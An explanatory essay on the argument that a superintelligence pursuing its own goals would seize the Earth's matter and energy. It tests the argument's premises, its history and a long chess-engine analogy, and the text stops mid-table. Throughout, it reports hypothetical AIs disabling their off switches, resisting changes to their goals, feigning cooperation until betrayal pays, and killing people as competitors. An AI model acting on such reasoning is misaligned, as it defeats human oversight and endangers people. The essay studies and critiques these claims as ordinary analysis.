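# What a Superintelligence Pursuing Its Own Goals Would Do to the Physical World

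## What does the argument claim, and where did it come from?

A superintelligence, which nobody has built, would be an AI system far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task, including planning and invention. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what such a system would do. The most influential answer is that a superintelligence with its own goals would take over the Earth's matter and energy to pursue them, and that people would probably not survive. Writers on the subject often picture the result as a planet covered with power plants and computers.

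Set out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. The superintelligence would pursue goals. It would choose actions for where they lead, and keep at it when something got in the way.
3. It would reach those goals even if people tried to stop it.
4. Its goals would differ from ours.
5. Almost any goal of that kind is easier to reach with more matter, more energy and more control over events.
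6. The superintelligence would therefore remake the Earth in ways that people could not survive or would reject.

The argument requires all five premises to be true. A machine with alien goals is an engineering problem if people can simply switch it off, and a machine that nobody can switch off might be very good for people if it shares their goals.

The conclusion also covers two outcomes that authors do not always distinguish. Either everybody dies, or people survive but misaligned systems (systems with goals that their makers did not intend and would reject) gain effectively all power. Writers on AI safety call that loss of power a takeover, whether or not anyone survives.

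The six steps don't require a machine to hate or resent people, or to want to rule them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for about two decades, was already making this point in 2010, when it was called the Singularity Institute. Its researchers regarded robots that rebel against their low status as science fiction. They warned instead that human survival takes scarce resources, and that a machine may have other uses for them. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) added that a machine that did not evolve as people did has no built-in lust for power, but no built-in fairness or compassion either. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) compares the machine to builders who clear crabgrass from a site because they want the ground, though they have nothing against the crabgrass.

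### The terms

Optimising means choosing actions so that the world ends up as high as possible on some ranking of outcomes. A navigation app optimises when it ranks routes by driving time and picks the quickest, though it considers only a road map.

A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because that helps with a final goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and the author of the most widely used AI textbook, illustrated the difference in Scientific American with a robot whose only order is to fetch coffee. Fetching coffee is its final goal, and staying switched on is an instrumental goal because the robot can't fetch coffee when it is off. The robot therefore has a reason to disable its off switch, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

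The other two terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the example of a brilliant machine that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and the thesis depends on that narrow sense. To show why, he borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. We might well call this man irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

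The thesis is only about which minds are possible. Bostrom adds in a note that it does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked. The thesis does not establish premise 4 either, but it removes one common reason for doubting that premise, the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself that it ought to be kind.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different final goals would share instrumental goals such as survival, resources and power. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, compare these shared goals to fuel stops. Nearly all drivers stop for fuel, so we can predict the stop without knowing the destination. Bostrom lists five such goals for an intelligent machine: staying in existence, keeping its final goals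 unchanged, thinking better, improving its technology and acquiring resources. In his informal statement of the thesis, "almost any" intelligent agent would be likely to pursue some of these goals, while his formal statement says "many" agents would. The argument above needs something close to "almost any".

### How the idea developed

Premise 1 is the oldest part of the argument. Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep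 it under control. Good did not mean this mainly as a warning. The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

The argument still lacked an account of what the machine would be trying to do. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, supplied part of one in an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names* (Minsky 1984). He warned that the more freedom people give their programs to choose the means, the more likely they are to find out too late that the programs misunderstood their wishes. People also deceive themselves about what they wish for. If programs made themselves steadily more powerful, Minsky thought, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for them to put their goals ahead of ours.

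Minsky is also usually credited with a thought experiment about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A very capable machine is asked to prove it but has too little computing power, and the most direct remedy is to take over the Earth's resources and build supercomputers from them. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, describes a version in which the machine converts the whole solar system into computing matter and humanity dies in the process. The story is meant to show that even a harmless goal could lead to catastrophe. AI did help to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 without any such disaster, but this neither confirms nor refutes Minsky's reasoning, which concerns a machine that could overpower humanity and has no goal besides the proof. Around 1990 Minsky made the same point about chess, saying that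 a machine trying to play perfectly might adopt the subgoal of turning the universe's resources into computers.

The best-known example dates from 2003, when Yudkowsky mentioned it on a mailing list and Bostrom used it in a paper on the ethics of AI. In it, an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. People might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it does better without them. Human bodies also contain atoms that could become paperclips. Such a system would steer towards a future with a great many paperclips and no people. Bostrom has said that he does not expect this particular scenario to happen. The example uses paperclips because they are dull, so readers will not suppose that the AI is hostile to people.

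Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, turned examples of this kind into a general claim. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that even a robot that plays chess would be dangerous without careful design. The robot needs computers to run on, and Omohundro explains in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) that it could also use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. A later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), reduces each drive to a conditional. If your goal is to play good chess, and you could play more of it by copying yourself, then you should try to copy yourself. By the same reasoning, the machine should resist changes to its goal, since it would play less chess if it stopped caring about it.

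Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom later objected to the word because it suggests that the machine feels an urge. Most adults file a tax return for instrumental reasons, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

In the same year Yudkowsky wrote the sentence that people quote most often: the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of ...". It appears in a chapter of the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), where he imagines an AI that has gained control of molecular manufacturing, the building of objects atom by atom. The AI could then rearrange the matter of the solar system to suit its goal without needing robot armies or blackmail, and this would kill living things unless the goal took account of them.

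Bostrom's 2012 paper combines the two halves of the argument. Orthogonality means that a superintelligence may not share human values, and instrumental convergence means that it may interfere with people even if its goal looks harmless. Bostrom gives the example of a machine that calculates the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for a long time, and even benefit them, because cooperation gets more digits calculated. But its good conduct would last only as long as it served that goal, so the machine would change its behaviour at once if destroying humanity would yield more digits.

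The book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a general readership. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) describes it as "unabashedly a weird book" that took seriously possibilities such as an AI converting the entire Earth into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. The review contrasts it with Russell's later *Human Compatible*, which made much the same risk sound respectable.

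Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem*, from the same year, sets out all the premises in a few pages. For premise 1, MIRI cites how quickly machines have overtaken people once they could do a task at all. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to playing better than any human in three days. For premise 2, MIRI argues that a system able to finish a large engineering project despite repeated setbacks has to keep returning to its target whatever happens. This persistence is all MIRI means by goal-oriented behaviour, and its example is the chess program Stockfish, which needs no feelings about winning.

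MIRI expects the goals to be the wrong ones because developers train modern AI systems rather than design them part by part. Training rewards behaviour that developers can observe, but they know little about what forms inside the system. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced, among other things, a taste for sweets.

For premise 3, MIRI asks the reader to imagine, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, which amounts to about two centuries of thought every week. MIRI grants that experiments take time and that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, but still expects a contest with humanity to be as one-sided as a modern army fighting one from the eleventh century.

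People could then die in several ways. The system might take the air, water and sunlight they need to live. It might kill them to remove competitors, since people who have built one superintelligence could build another with different goals. Or it might ignore them while its self-replicating machinery gave off enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable, which MIRI thinks could take only a few months. MIRI says it cannot predict which of these would happen, but denies that this is any comfort, because uncertainty does not make the odds even, just as a lottery ticket that could win or lose is still much more likely to lose. MIRI's research leadership thinks that unless governments respond aggressively in the near term, the probability of extinction is "upward of 90%". MIRI wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

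### Who accepts it and who does not

Few of the prominent people who worry about extinction have committed to a figure like that one. *The simple case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (Zhang, 2026) defends a current version of the argument and concludes that human displacement or extinction is highly probable on the present course. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in AI, once put the chance of extinction within twenty years at 10%, and another time put the chance of "the existential threat" at more than 50%. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever also signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A person can sign it without accepting all six steps. A commenter under *The Problem* on LessWrong took a middle position and would have objected less if the essay had claimed only that AI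 is extremely dangerous and human survival uncertain. The commenter thought that MIRI relies on a very fast jump to superintelligence, and that three years of working with near-human systems beforehand would make the outcome much harder to predict.

Others reject the argument outright or think it too weak to act on. The economist Robin Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that the arguments he had heard did not persuade him and that it was too early to put much effort into the problem. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, collected in September 2024. They found bold claims with little support, a habit of describing machines as people, and hardly any attention to the infrastructure, companies and politics on which AI depends. They would prefer regulators to look at how people and institutions use AI now. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies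 around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, dismisses Omohundro's drives in its title and calls a Vox article on why people should take the dangers of AI seriously well written but misguided. Its author takes Omohundro to be claiming that, for goal-seeking systems of the kind that already exist, the goal always justifies the means.

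## What does the comparison with a chess engine show?

One objection to Premise 3, that a superintelligence would reach its goals even if people tried to stop it, is that nobody can describe how it would do so. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a comparison to Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that someone playing Stockfish 17 could not predict its moves but could easily predict that it would win. They expect that as AI systems acting in the real world get smarter, it will likewise become easier to predict that they will reach their goals, even as their actions become harder to predict.

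It is almost a matter of logic that a weaker player can't predict exactly which moves a stronger one will make. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were weaker players, so they couldn't predict its moves unaided, although they still knew that it would play to win.

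The principle takes its name from the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation breaks down once minds greater than ours exist. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, rejects the idea that we can know nothing about such minds. It uses the term to mean that we become less sure of a system's actions and more sure of where they will lead.

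Yudkowsky gave an earlier version of the argument in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), where he asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better player than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and would guess the same next move for either. His belief affects only the outcome he expects, which is that Kasparov will probably win. A draw or a loss would count against the belief, so it is testable even though he can't use it to predict any move.

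Yudkowsky's other example, which has no opponent, is a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict which way the car will go at any junction, but you were confident enough of arriving to get in. Yudkowsky says this confidence rests on your friend wanting you to catch your flight, planning well enough to get you there, and knowing the city, so you don't need information about any particular street.

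### Why the two beliefs are consistent

It is puzzling that someone can be confident of a chess game's result without knowing what the moves will be. The rules are public and the moves determine the result, so a full set of beliefs about the moves should already include a belief about the result.

*Vingean uncertainty* makes the puzzle clearer with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, with the probabilities you would write down for Deep Blue in the same position. You therefore have the same expectations about either opponent's next move in any given position, but you expect a decent player to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue.

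A reasoner with unlimited computing power could not hold both beliefs. It would use the move probabilities to calculate how often each side wins across every possible game, and it would get the same forecast for both opponents. If it knew that Deep Blue was stronger, it would have to revise its guesses about the moves until they fitted that fact. Neither people nor computers can do this calculation. Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, or about 10^16 a year, while a common estimate of the number of possible chess games is 10^120. Even Stockfish can't work out everything that follows from the rules. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which the engine recommended a line as winning when it was actually a draw. We therefore can't use our knowledge of Deep Blue's strength to correct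 our guesses about single moves, and we hold it as a separate belief about the result.

An unexpected move has different implications depending on which opponent plays it. Suppose you gave one move a 40% chance and another 1%, and Deep Blue plays the 1% move. Deep Blue picks the move it calculates has the best chance of winning, so it must have rated this one above the move you expected and every other move. The move you expected may be worse than you thought. But since Deep Blue also rated the 1% move above all the others, the more likely explanation is that this move is much better than you thought, and your position is worse than you thought. If RandomBlue plays the same move, its random number generator has picked a move you were right to think poor, and you can expect to win sooner.

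So you can learn something about the position from a strong player's surprising move, but not from the same move by a random player. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the stronger player knows more truths than you do about the possible games, and that you learn one of them from each surprising move.

One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that we can't calculate a pinball's path either, yet we know it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether that makes gravity intelligent. Another replied that we can predict where the ball will end up from how it is likely to behave at each bumper, but we can't predict that Kasparov will win from the probabilities of his individual moves unless we know he is trying to win. A third offered a shorter test, pointing out that water never flows uphill for a while in order to flow further downhill later.

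Another commenter thought there was nothing remarkable to explain. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Every control system works like this, because it adjusts its actions to produce the result. This seems right about the airport example, and it slightly undercuts Yudkowsky and Soares's surprise that computer science has no standard version of their idea, since control theory covers half of it. Control theory doesn't cover the chess example, where an opponent's move teaches you something about a game whose rules you already knew.

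The thermostat comparison helps the argument by making the inference look more ordinary, but it also shows how the inference can fail. A thermostat connected to a small heater will not keep a room at 20°C in January with the windows open, even if it controls the heater perfectly.

### How sure is the win?

Chess players have put numbers on predictions of this kind for decades. An Elo rating is a number for a player's strength that comes only from results. The expected score of the weaker of two players is

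E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the gap between their ratings. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. The formula contains no chess whatever, just two ratings. Each 400 points of difference multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

The Norwegian grandmaster Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating of any human, 2,882, in May 2014, according to Guinness World Records. If we put Stockfish at 3,700, the rating difference D is 818. Then 10^(818/400) is about 111, and Carlsen's expected score E is 1/112, or 0.9%.

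The 0.9% is an expected score, which counts a draw as half a win, so Carlsen at his peak could earn it with one draw in every 56 games and no wins. Draws matter a good deal at the top level. In a test reported in Schröder's *Diary STC rating list*, a January 2026 build of Stockfish played 27,000 games against other engines, winning 8,937, drawing 16,705 and losing 1,358. Although it won only a third of its games, it scored 64%, the expected result for a lead of 100 rating points.

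The 3,700 is a round number, and ratings vary between lists. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 3,553, 3,627 or 3,665, depending on how much time the engines have. CCRL (2026), a volunteer testing group, rated the previous version at 3,792 in fast games on eight processors. Across that range, Carlsen's expected score falls from about 2% to 0.5%. For chess with shuffled starting positions, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) reports 3,829 for Stockfish 18 on one list and 4,093 on another, and strongly advises readers to consult other groups' lists as well. Stockfish 19 has since gained up to 44 points over version 18 in its developers' tests.

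A bigger problem is that 3,700 and 2,882 are not on the same scale, because engines are rated on games against other engines and people on games against other people. The chess site Lichess warns that ratings compare players only within a single pool. In *elo ratings in stockfish*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman treats it as common knowledge that engine ratings exaggerate differences in human terms. If so, the real gap is smaller than 818 points.

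The formula is also at its weakest when one side nearly always wins. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, uses a table instead, and the two part company as the gap grows:

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score by the formula | In FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 36% |
| 200 | 24% | 24% |
| 400 | 9.1% | 8% |
| 600 | 3.1% | 2% |
| 818 | 0.9% | 0% |

FIDE counts any rating gap above 735 points as a certain win for the stronger player. It describes the gap after a perfect score as "necessarily indeterminate" and records it as 800 by convention. A player who wins every game might be 800 points stronger than the opposition or 3,000, and we can't tell which from the results.

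Large rating gaps cause problems even among human players. FIDE used to treat every gap above 400 points as 400, so a top player gained at least 0.8 points for each win over a much weaker one. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, gained nine points from eleven wins against players rated as low as 1,800. FIDE then abolished the rule for players rated 2,650 or more.

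The engine would still win a match against the human champion. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that Stockfish 11 would match the champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time, or about seven seconds for the whole game if the champion had two hours. So 0.9% is best read loosely, as "almost never".

### Intelligence as steering

Stockfish can only play chess, so the comparison needs an idea of skill that also applies to other tasks. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction, which means correctly expecting what will happen, and steering, which means acting to bring about a chosen outcome. Stockfish steers the chessboard towards checkmating the human's king, whatever the human tries "short of turning Stockfish off".

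In *Measuring Optimization Power*, another essay from 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure steering. It starts with the share of all possible outcomes that the system ranks at least as high as the one it achieved. This share is the size of the target the system hit. The system's optimisation power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the inverse of that share.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of a system that gets the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or one in four, are at least that good, so the result counts as 2 bits of optimisation. Getting the best outcome would be 3 bits, since each extra bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good. A one-in-a-million result is 19.9 bits.

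The same calculation works for the drive to the airport. Suppose the drive has ten junctions with three choices at each, which makes 59,049 possible routes. If 60 of them end at the airport, a driver who turned at random would get there about once in a thousand tries. A friend who reliably gets you there is therefore steering with about 10 bits. You can work this out without knowing which of the 60 routes the friend will take.

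The measure needs two ingredients, and both cause trouble. One is a ranking of outcomes, which someone could make up after seeing the result. After 30 coin tosses, anyone can claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky's remedy is to attribute a goal only if doing so makes later events easier to predict.

It also matters how likely each outcome would be if nobody were steering. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observed that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the bits depend on the surroundings as well as on the person who wants the taco. The same commenter imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first counts as a vastly greater feat of optimisation, even though both are equally easy to press.

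The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* points out that a machine's solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, in which case nobody would need to fear the machine. The 2023 post tried to fix this by counting how much the system values each outcome. But in one version, adding a single terrible, imaginary outcome to the list could reduce any system's score to almost zero. The post does not arrive at a satisfactory formula.

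Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the bits for most real problems, so we can't use them to compare a future machine with humanity. But the measure does give "smarter" a meaning that requires only the ability to hit small targets, not consciousness or a humanlike mind.

### What the comparison supports and what it assumes

The comparison does answer the complaint that no one can say how a superintelligence would succeed. If a system plans much better than we do, we should expect to be unable to name a plan that would work for it, whether or not one exists. Our failure to think of one is therefore no reason to expect the system to fail.

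We expect a chess engine to win because it has an enormous record of games. The commenter with the thermostat made this point about Kasparov, whom we expect to beat ordinary masters because his results show that he can. No superintelligence has a record of contests with humanity, so someone who uses the comparison to support premise 3 has to assume that a superintelligence would be superior, or argue for it separately.

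We also know what Stockfish is trying to do. With a superintelligence we probably would not, since premise 4 has it pursuing something its makers never intended. We could then predict only that it will get whatever it is after, which rules out very little. *Vingean uncertainty* offers a partial reply. If we found a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables, we could tell that somebody had designed it to move energy efficiently, even if we had no idea what the energy was for. This may well be right, but it relies on instrumental convergence, which the chess comparison does not support. What happened to people might also be a side effect rather than part of the goal. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* notes that we could foresee a superintelligence's success without foreseeing its specific actions, and any side effects on people would depend on those actions.

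We can confidently predict that the stronger player will win only if the gap in skill is large and the game rewards skill. When Carlsen challenged Viswanathan Anand for the world title in 2013, their ratings were 2,870 and 2,775, according to FIDE's *Magnus Carlsen*. The formula gives Carlsen an expected score of 63% per game, so he was far from certain to win any one game. No gap in skill would help at noughts and crosses, where anyone can learn perfect play, or at roulette, which involves no skill. Stockfish also starts with as many pieces as its opponent, and a weaker player with enough extra material can beat it. Its superiority is also limited to moves on the board. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* remarks that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might play, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board.

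Finally, in chess one side's win is the other side's loss, but being good at steering toward an outcome doesn't imply that anyone else loses. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the destination a free parameter, which is the orthogonality thesis again. Two equally able generals can fight on opposite sides. Stockfish's rating is therefore not evidence about whether a powerful machine's goals are good or bad for people. The friend driving to the airport is as unpredictable at each junction as Stockfish is at each move, and just as likely to reach the goal, which the passenger shares.

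## How far does the physical world resemble a chess game?

Stockfish's record comes from games in which both sides start with the same pieces. A superintelligence would start from a much worse position, because people own the power stations, factories and weapons. Chess players have long played games at material odds, in which the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. Engines have now played more than a million of these games against people, which provides good evidence of how far skill can make up for a bad start.

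### Chess with pieces missing

In November 2020 Hikaru Nakamura played eight games against Dragon, a new version of the engine Komodo, which began every game two pawns short. Each side had fifteen minutes plus ten seconds a move. Dragon won five games and drew three. Copeland, in *Nakamura To Play New 'Dragon' Engine In Odds Match*, lists prizes for Nakamura of $250 for each win and $100 for each draw, so he earned $300. Kaufman, who helped to develop Komodo, wrote in *Dragon versus Nakamura* (2020) that Nakamura had played too quickly and that reading messages had distracted him, so the score may overstate the engine's advantage.

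A knight, worth about three pawns, was too large a handicap for the chess engine Komodo. Earlier that year, it started without a knight and lost 5–1 to the grandmaster David Smerdon. Smerdon put Komodo's rating 900 points above his own, a gap that would give it 99.5% of the points in normal chess, but it scored only 17% without the knight.

Smerdon, in *Knight Slays Dragon*, explains how he did it. He lost the first game after blundering the extra piece back. From then on he exchanged pieces whenever he could, even if it meant losing a pawn, and in the last three games he built a wall of pawns across the centre that left the engine few tactical chances. He had decided to simplify the position "at all costs", even when stronger moves were available. Exchanges help the side that is ahead because an extra piece counts for more at five against four than at nine against eight.

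Since then, volunteers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero to play games that they start without particular pieces. Leela is an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself. The table compares some of their results with the two Komodo matches. "3 min + 2 s" means each player has three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move. Games that fast are called blitz, and games lasting hours are called classical.

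| Year | Engine starts without | Opponents (FIDE rating) | Time per player | Engine's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | two pawns | Nakamura (over 2,700) | 15 min + 10 s | 81% |
| 2020 | a knight | Smerdon (just over 2,500) | 15 min + 10 s | 17% |
| Early 2025 | a knight | Joel Benjamin (grandmaster) | 60 min + 30 s | 44% |
| 2025 | a knight | grandmasters in the world top fifty | mostly 3 min + 2 s | about 92% |
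| 2025 | a rook | grandmasters in the world top fifty (average 2,714) | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 75% |
| 2025 | a rook | 17 players in Jerusalem (average 2,166) | 90 min + 30 s | 71% |
| 2025 | the queen | Jaan Ehlvest (2,532) | 3 min | 75% |

Kaufman, who runs these versions of Leela on his home computers, reports in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that the top-fifty grandmasters had played about 180 blitz games with an extra knight and had not won one. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook, and was surprised that the larger handicap did not help him more.

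The two rows for rook odds show how much Leela's performance depends on the time allowed. Leela performed like a player rated 2,909 in blitz but 2,321 in the long games in Jerusalem, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). In *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, the project explains that extra time helps the weaker player much more than the stronger one. Even with hours to think, the humans in Jerusalem had little room for error. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, as Lichess measures it, and some players lost with 92%.

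From these games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a classical match would be fair against a human rated about 2,600 if Leela starts without a knight, and about 2,400 if it starts without a rook. Both ratings are more than a thousand points below those of the best engines. Even though engine and human ratings aren't directly comparable, an extra piece clearly makes up for a very large difference in skill when the player has time to use it.

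*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses chess to argue that "Superintelligence is not omnipotence." It puts AlphaZero, a chess engine from 2017, at about 3,500 rating points and the value of a pawn at about 200. Without its queen, AlphaZero should then play like someone rated 1,500, and any grandmaster should beat it easily.

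The moral is sound, but the estimate was far too low for an engine trained to play without its queen. According to a survey in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a player in spring 2025 needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2,767 to break even against Leela at queen odds when Leela had White. That is roughly 2,500 on FIDE's scale. Ehlvest, once the fifth-best player in the world, then lost to Leela 3–1, although Kaufman notes in the same piece that Ehlvest blamed his own haste.

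In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over thirty blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, and that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's top blitz players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so even one extra second per move helped a great deal.

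### Training to play from behind

An ordinary chess engine picks moves as if its opponent will find the best reply. This is a handicap in a lost position, because every move appears to lose and the engine has no basis for choosing the one that a person would probably answer wrongly.

Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and one of the programmers describe how Leela's volunteers changed this in stages. They had Leela play hundreds of thousands of games, always a piece down, against networks that imitate human players, so the new network learned both how to play without the piece and how people tend to respond. In February 2025 the team also changed the program so that it calculates with human-like replies at every step, which helps it find moves that people are likely to miss. The grandmaster Sadler observes that in odds chess, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping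 up the tension, sometimes by sacrificing even more pawns.

In March 2024, the Czech grandmaster David Navara beat the first knight-odds version 7–3 in blitz. A year later, top-fifty grandmasters could not win a game at the same odds. Faster computers account for some of this improvement, but Kaufman says the specially trained networks were much stronger than the earlier version and the new search gave another major boost.

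The Nakamura match had already given some evidence of the same effect. *Dragon vs GM Nakamura Analog Handicap Match* (2020) records that Dragon won one game and drew three on the first day, then won all four on the second after its team switched to a search mode that was about 100 points weaker against other engines. Someone on the forum then predicted that an engine built to set problems for people would beat the best human even without a rook. Another member, Uri Blass, who organised the Jerusalem event five years later, disagreed, writing that "rook is a rook".

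An engine's strength in normal chess was a poor guide to how well it could play from behind, because it had never learned what mistakes people make. A superintelligence is probably more dangerous than the early odds matches suggest, since today's AI systems learn from an immense amount of human writing and should know our weaknesses well. But Leela needed hundreds of thousands of practice games under exact rules, and nobody can practise taking over the world that way, because humanity can't be simulated nearly as accurately as chess.

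### Winning without being better at everything

Stockfish also misjudges some positions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a fortress, a position in which White has extra pieces but cannot break through, while Black can move the king back and forth forever. A beginner can see that it is a draw. But Stockfish rates it as winning for White until its search reaches the point where the rules end a game after fifty moves without progress, and Leela does no better.

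One commenter says the fault has lasted because Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it does well in a long series of test games, and fortresses are too rare for the gain to justify the extra code. The engine wins anyway because it can nearly always beat a person before such a position arises. The essay predicts the same of AI, and argues that a system better than people at everything except one set of visual puzzles could still take over the world.

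This argument works as long as the weakness is rare and nobody can bring it about deliberately. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur rated about 2,080 on Lichess, posted three blitz games in the discussion of the Nakamura match in which he had an extra rook and held Leela to a draw. He set up a pawn wall much like Smerdon's and moved his king back and forth, though Leela also allows repetition fairly readily when it is behind. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a program stronger than any professional, using a trick that researchers had discovered by training another program to look for weaknesses.

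People might find a similar weakness in a superintelligence, but they would need to find it in time. Pelrine's opponent could not notice that it kept losing to the same trick and change its play between games, but a superintelligence presumably could.

### Hidden information and unknown rules

Both chess players can see the whole board, but a planner in the physical world doesn't know what is in every warehouse, what a government has decided in private, or which of its messages somebody is reading.

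Skill still matters when information is hidden, though. In 2019 Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat professionals at six-player poker, where nobody sees the other players' cards. A superintelligence could also work to gather missing information, and its own plans would be hidden from us. But Pluribus showed its superiority over 10,000 hands, and even the best poker player loses many hands. A machine that would be switched off after its first failed takeover attempt couldn't rely on winning on average.

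Chess players also know all the rules. AlphaZero needed less than a day of training to overtake Stockfish because a computer can play out any chess game exactly, millions of times. Nobody has a complete list of rules for how a new drug affects the liver or how plasma behaves in a fusion reactor. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* considers a superhuman AI asked to design a fusion power plant, and predicts that it would start from known approaches, run imperfect simulations and choose experiments to improve the design. The AI would do this better than we do, but it would still have to wait for the results of the experiments.

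Yudkowsky replies that people extract very little from the evidence they have. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. But it couldn't yet know that the hypothesis was true, because three frames of an apple fit Newton's theory just as well. Physicists needed measurements of starlight and of Mercury's orbit to choose between the two theories. A cleverer scientist needs fewer experiments and can run many of them at once, but still needs some when existing data fit several answers.

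### Chaos

Some systems are hard to predict even when we know their rules perfectly. One example is a steel ball bouncing between round pegs. If the ball strikes a peg slightly to one side of the expected point, it leaves at a slightly different angle, and the error grows until it reaches the next peg. If the ball travels 10 cm between bounces and the radii of ball and peg add up to 2 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by about ten.

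If a forecast is useless once the error reaches 1 cm, the number of bounces you can predict is

n = log₁₀(1 cm / starting error)

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces you can predict |
|---|---|
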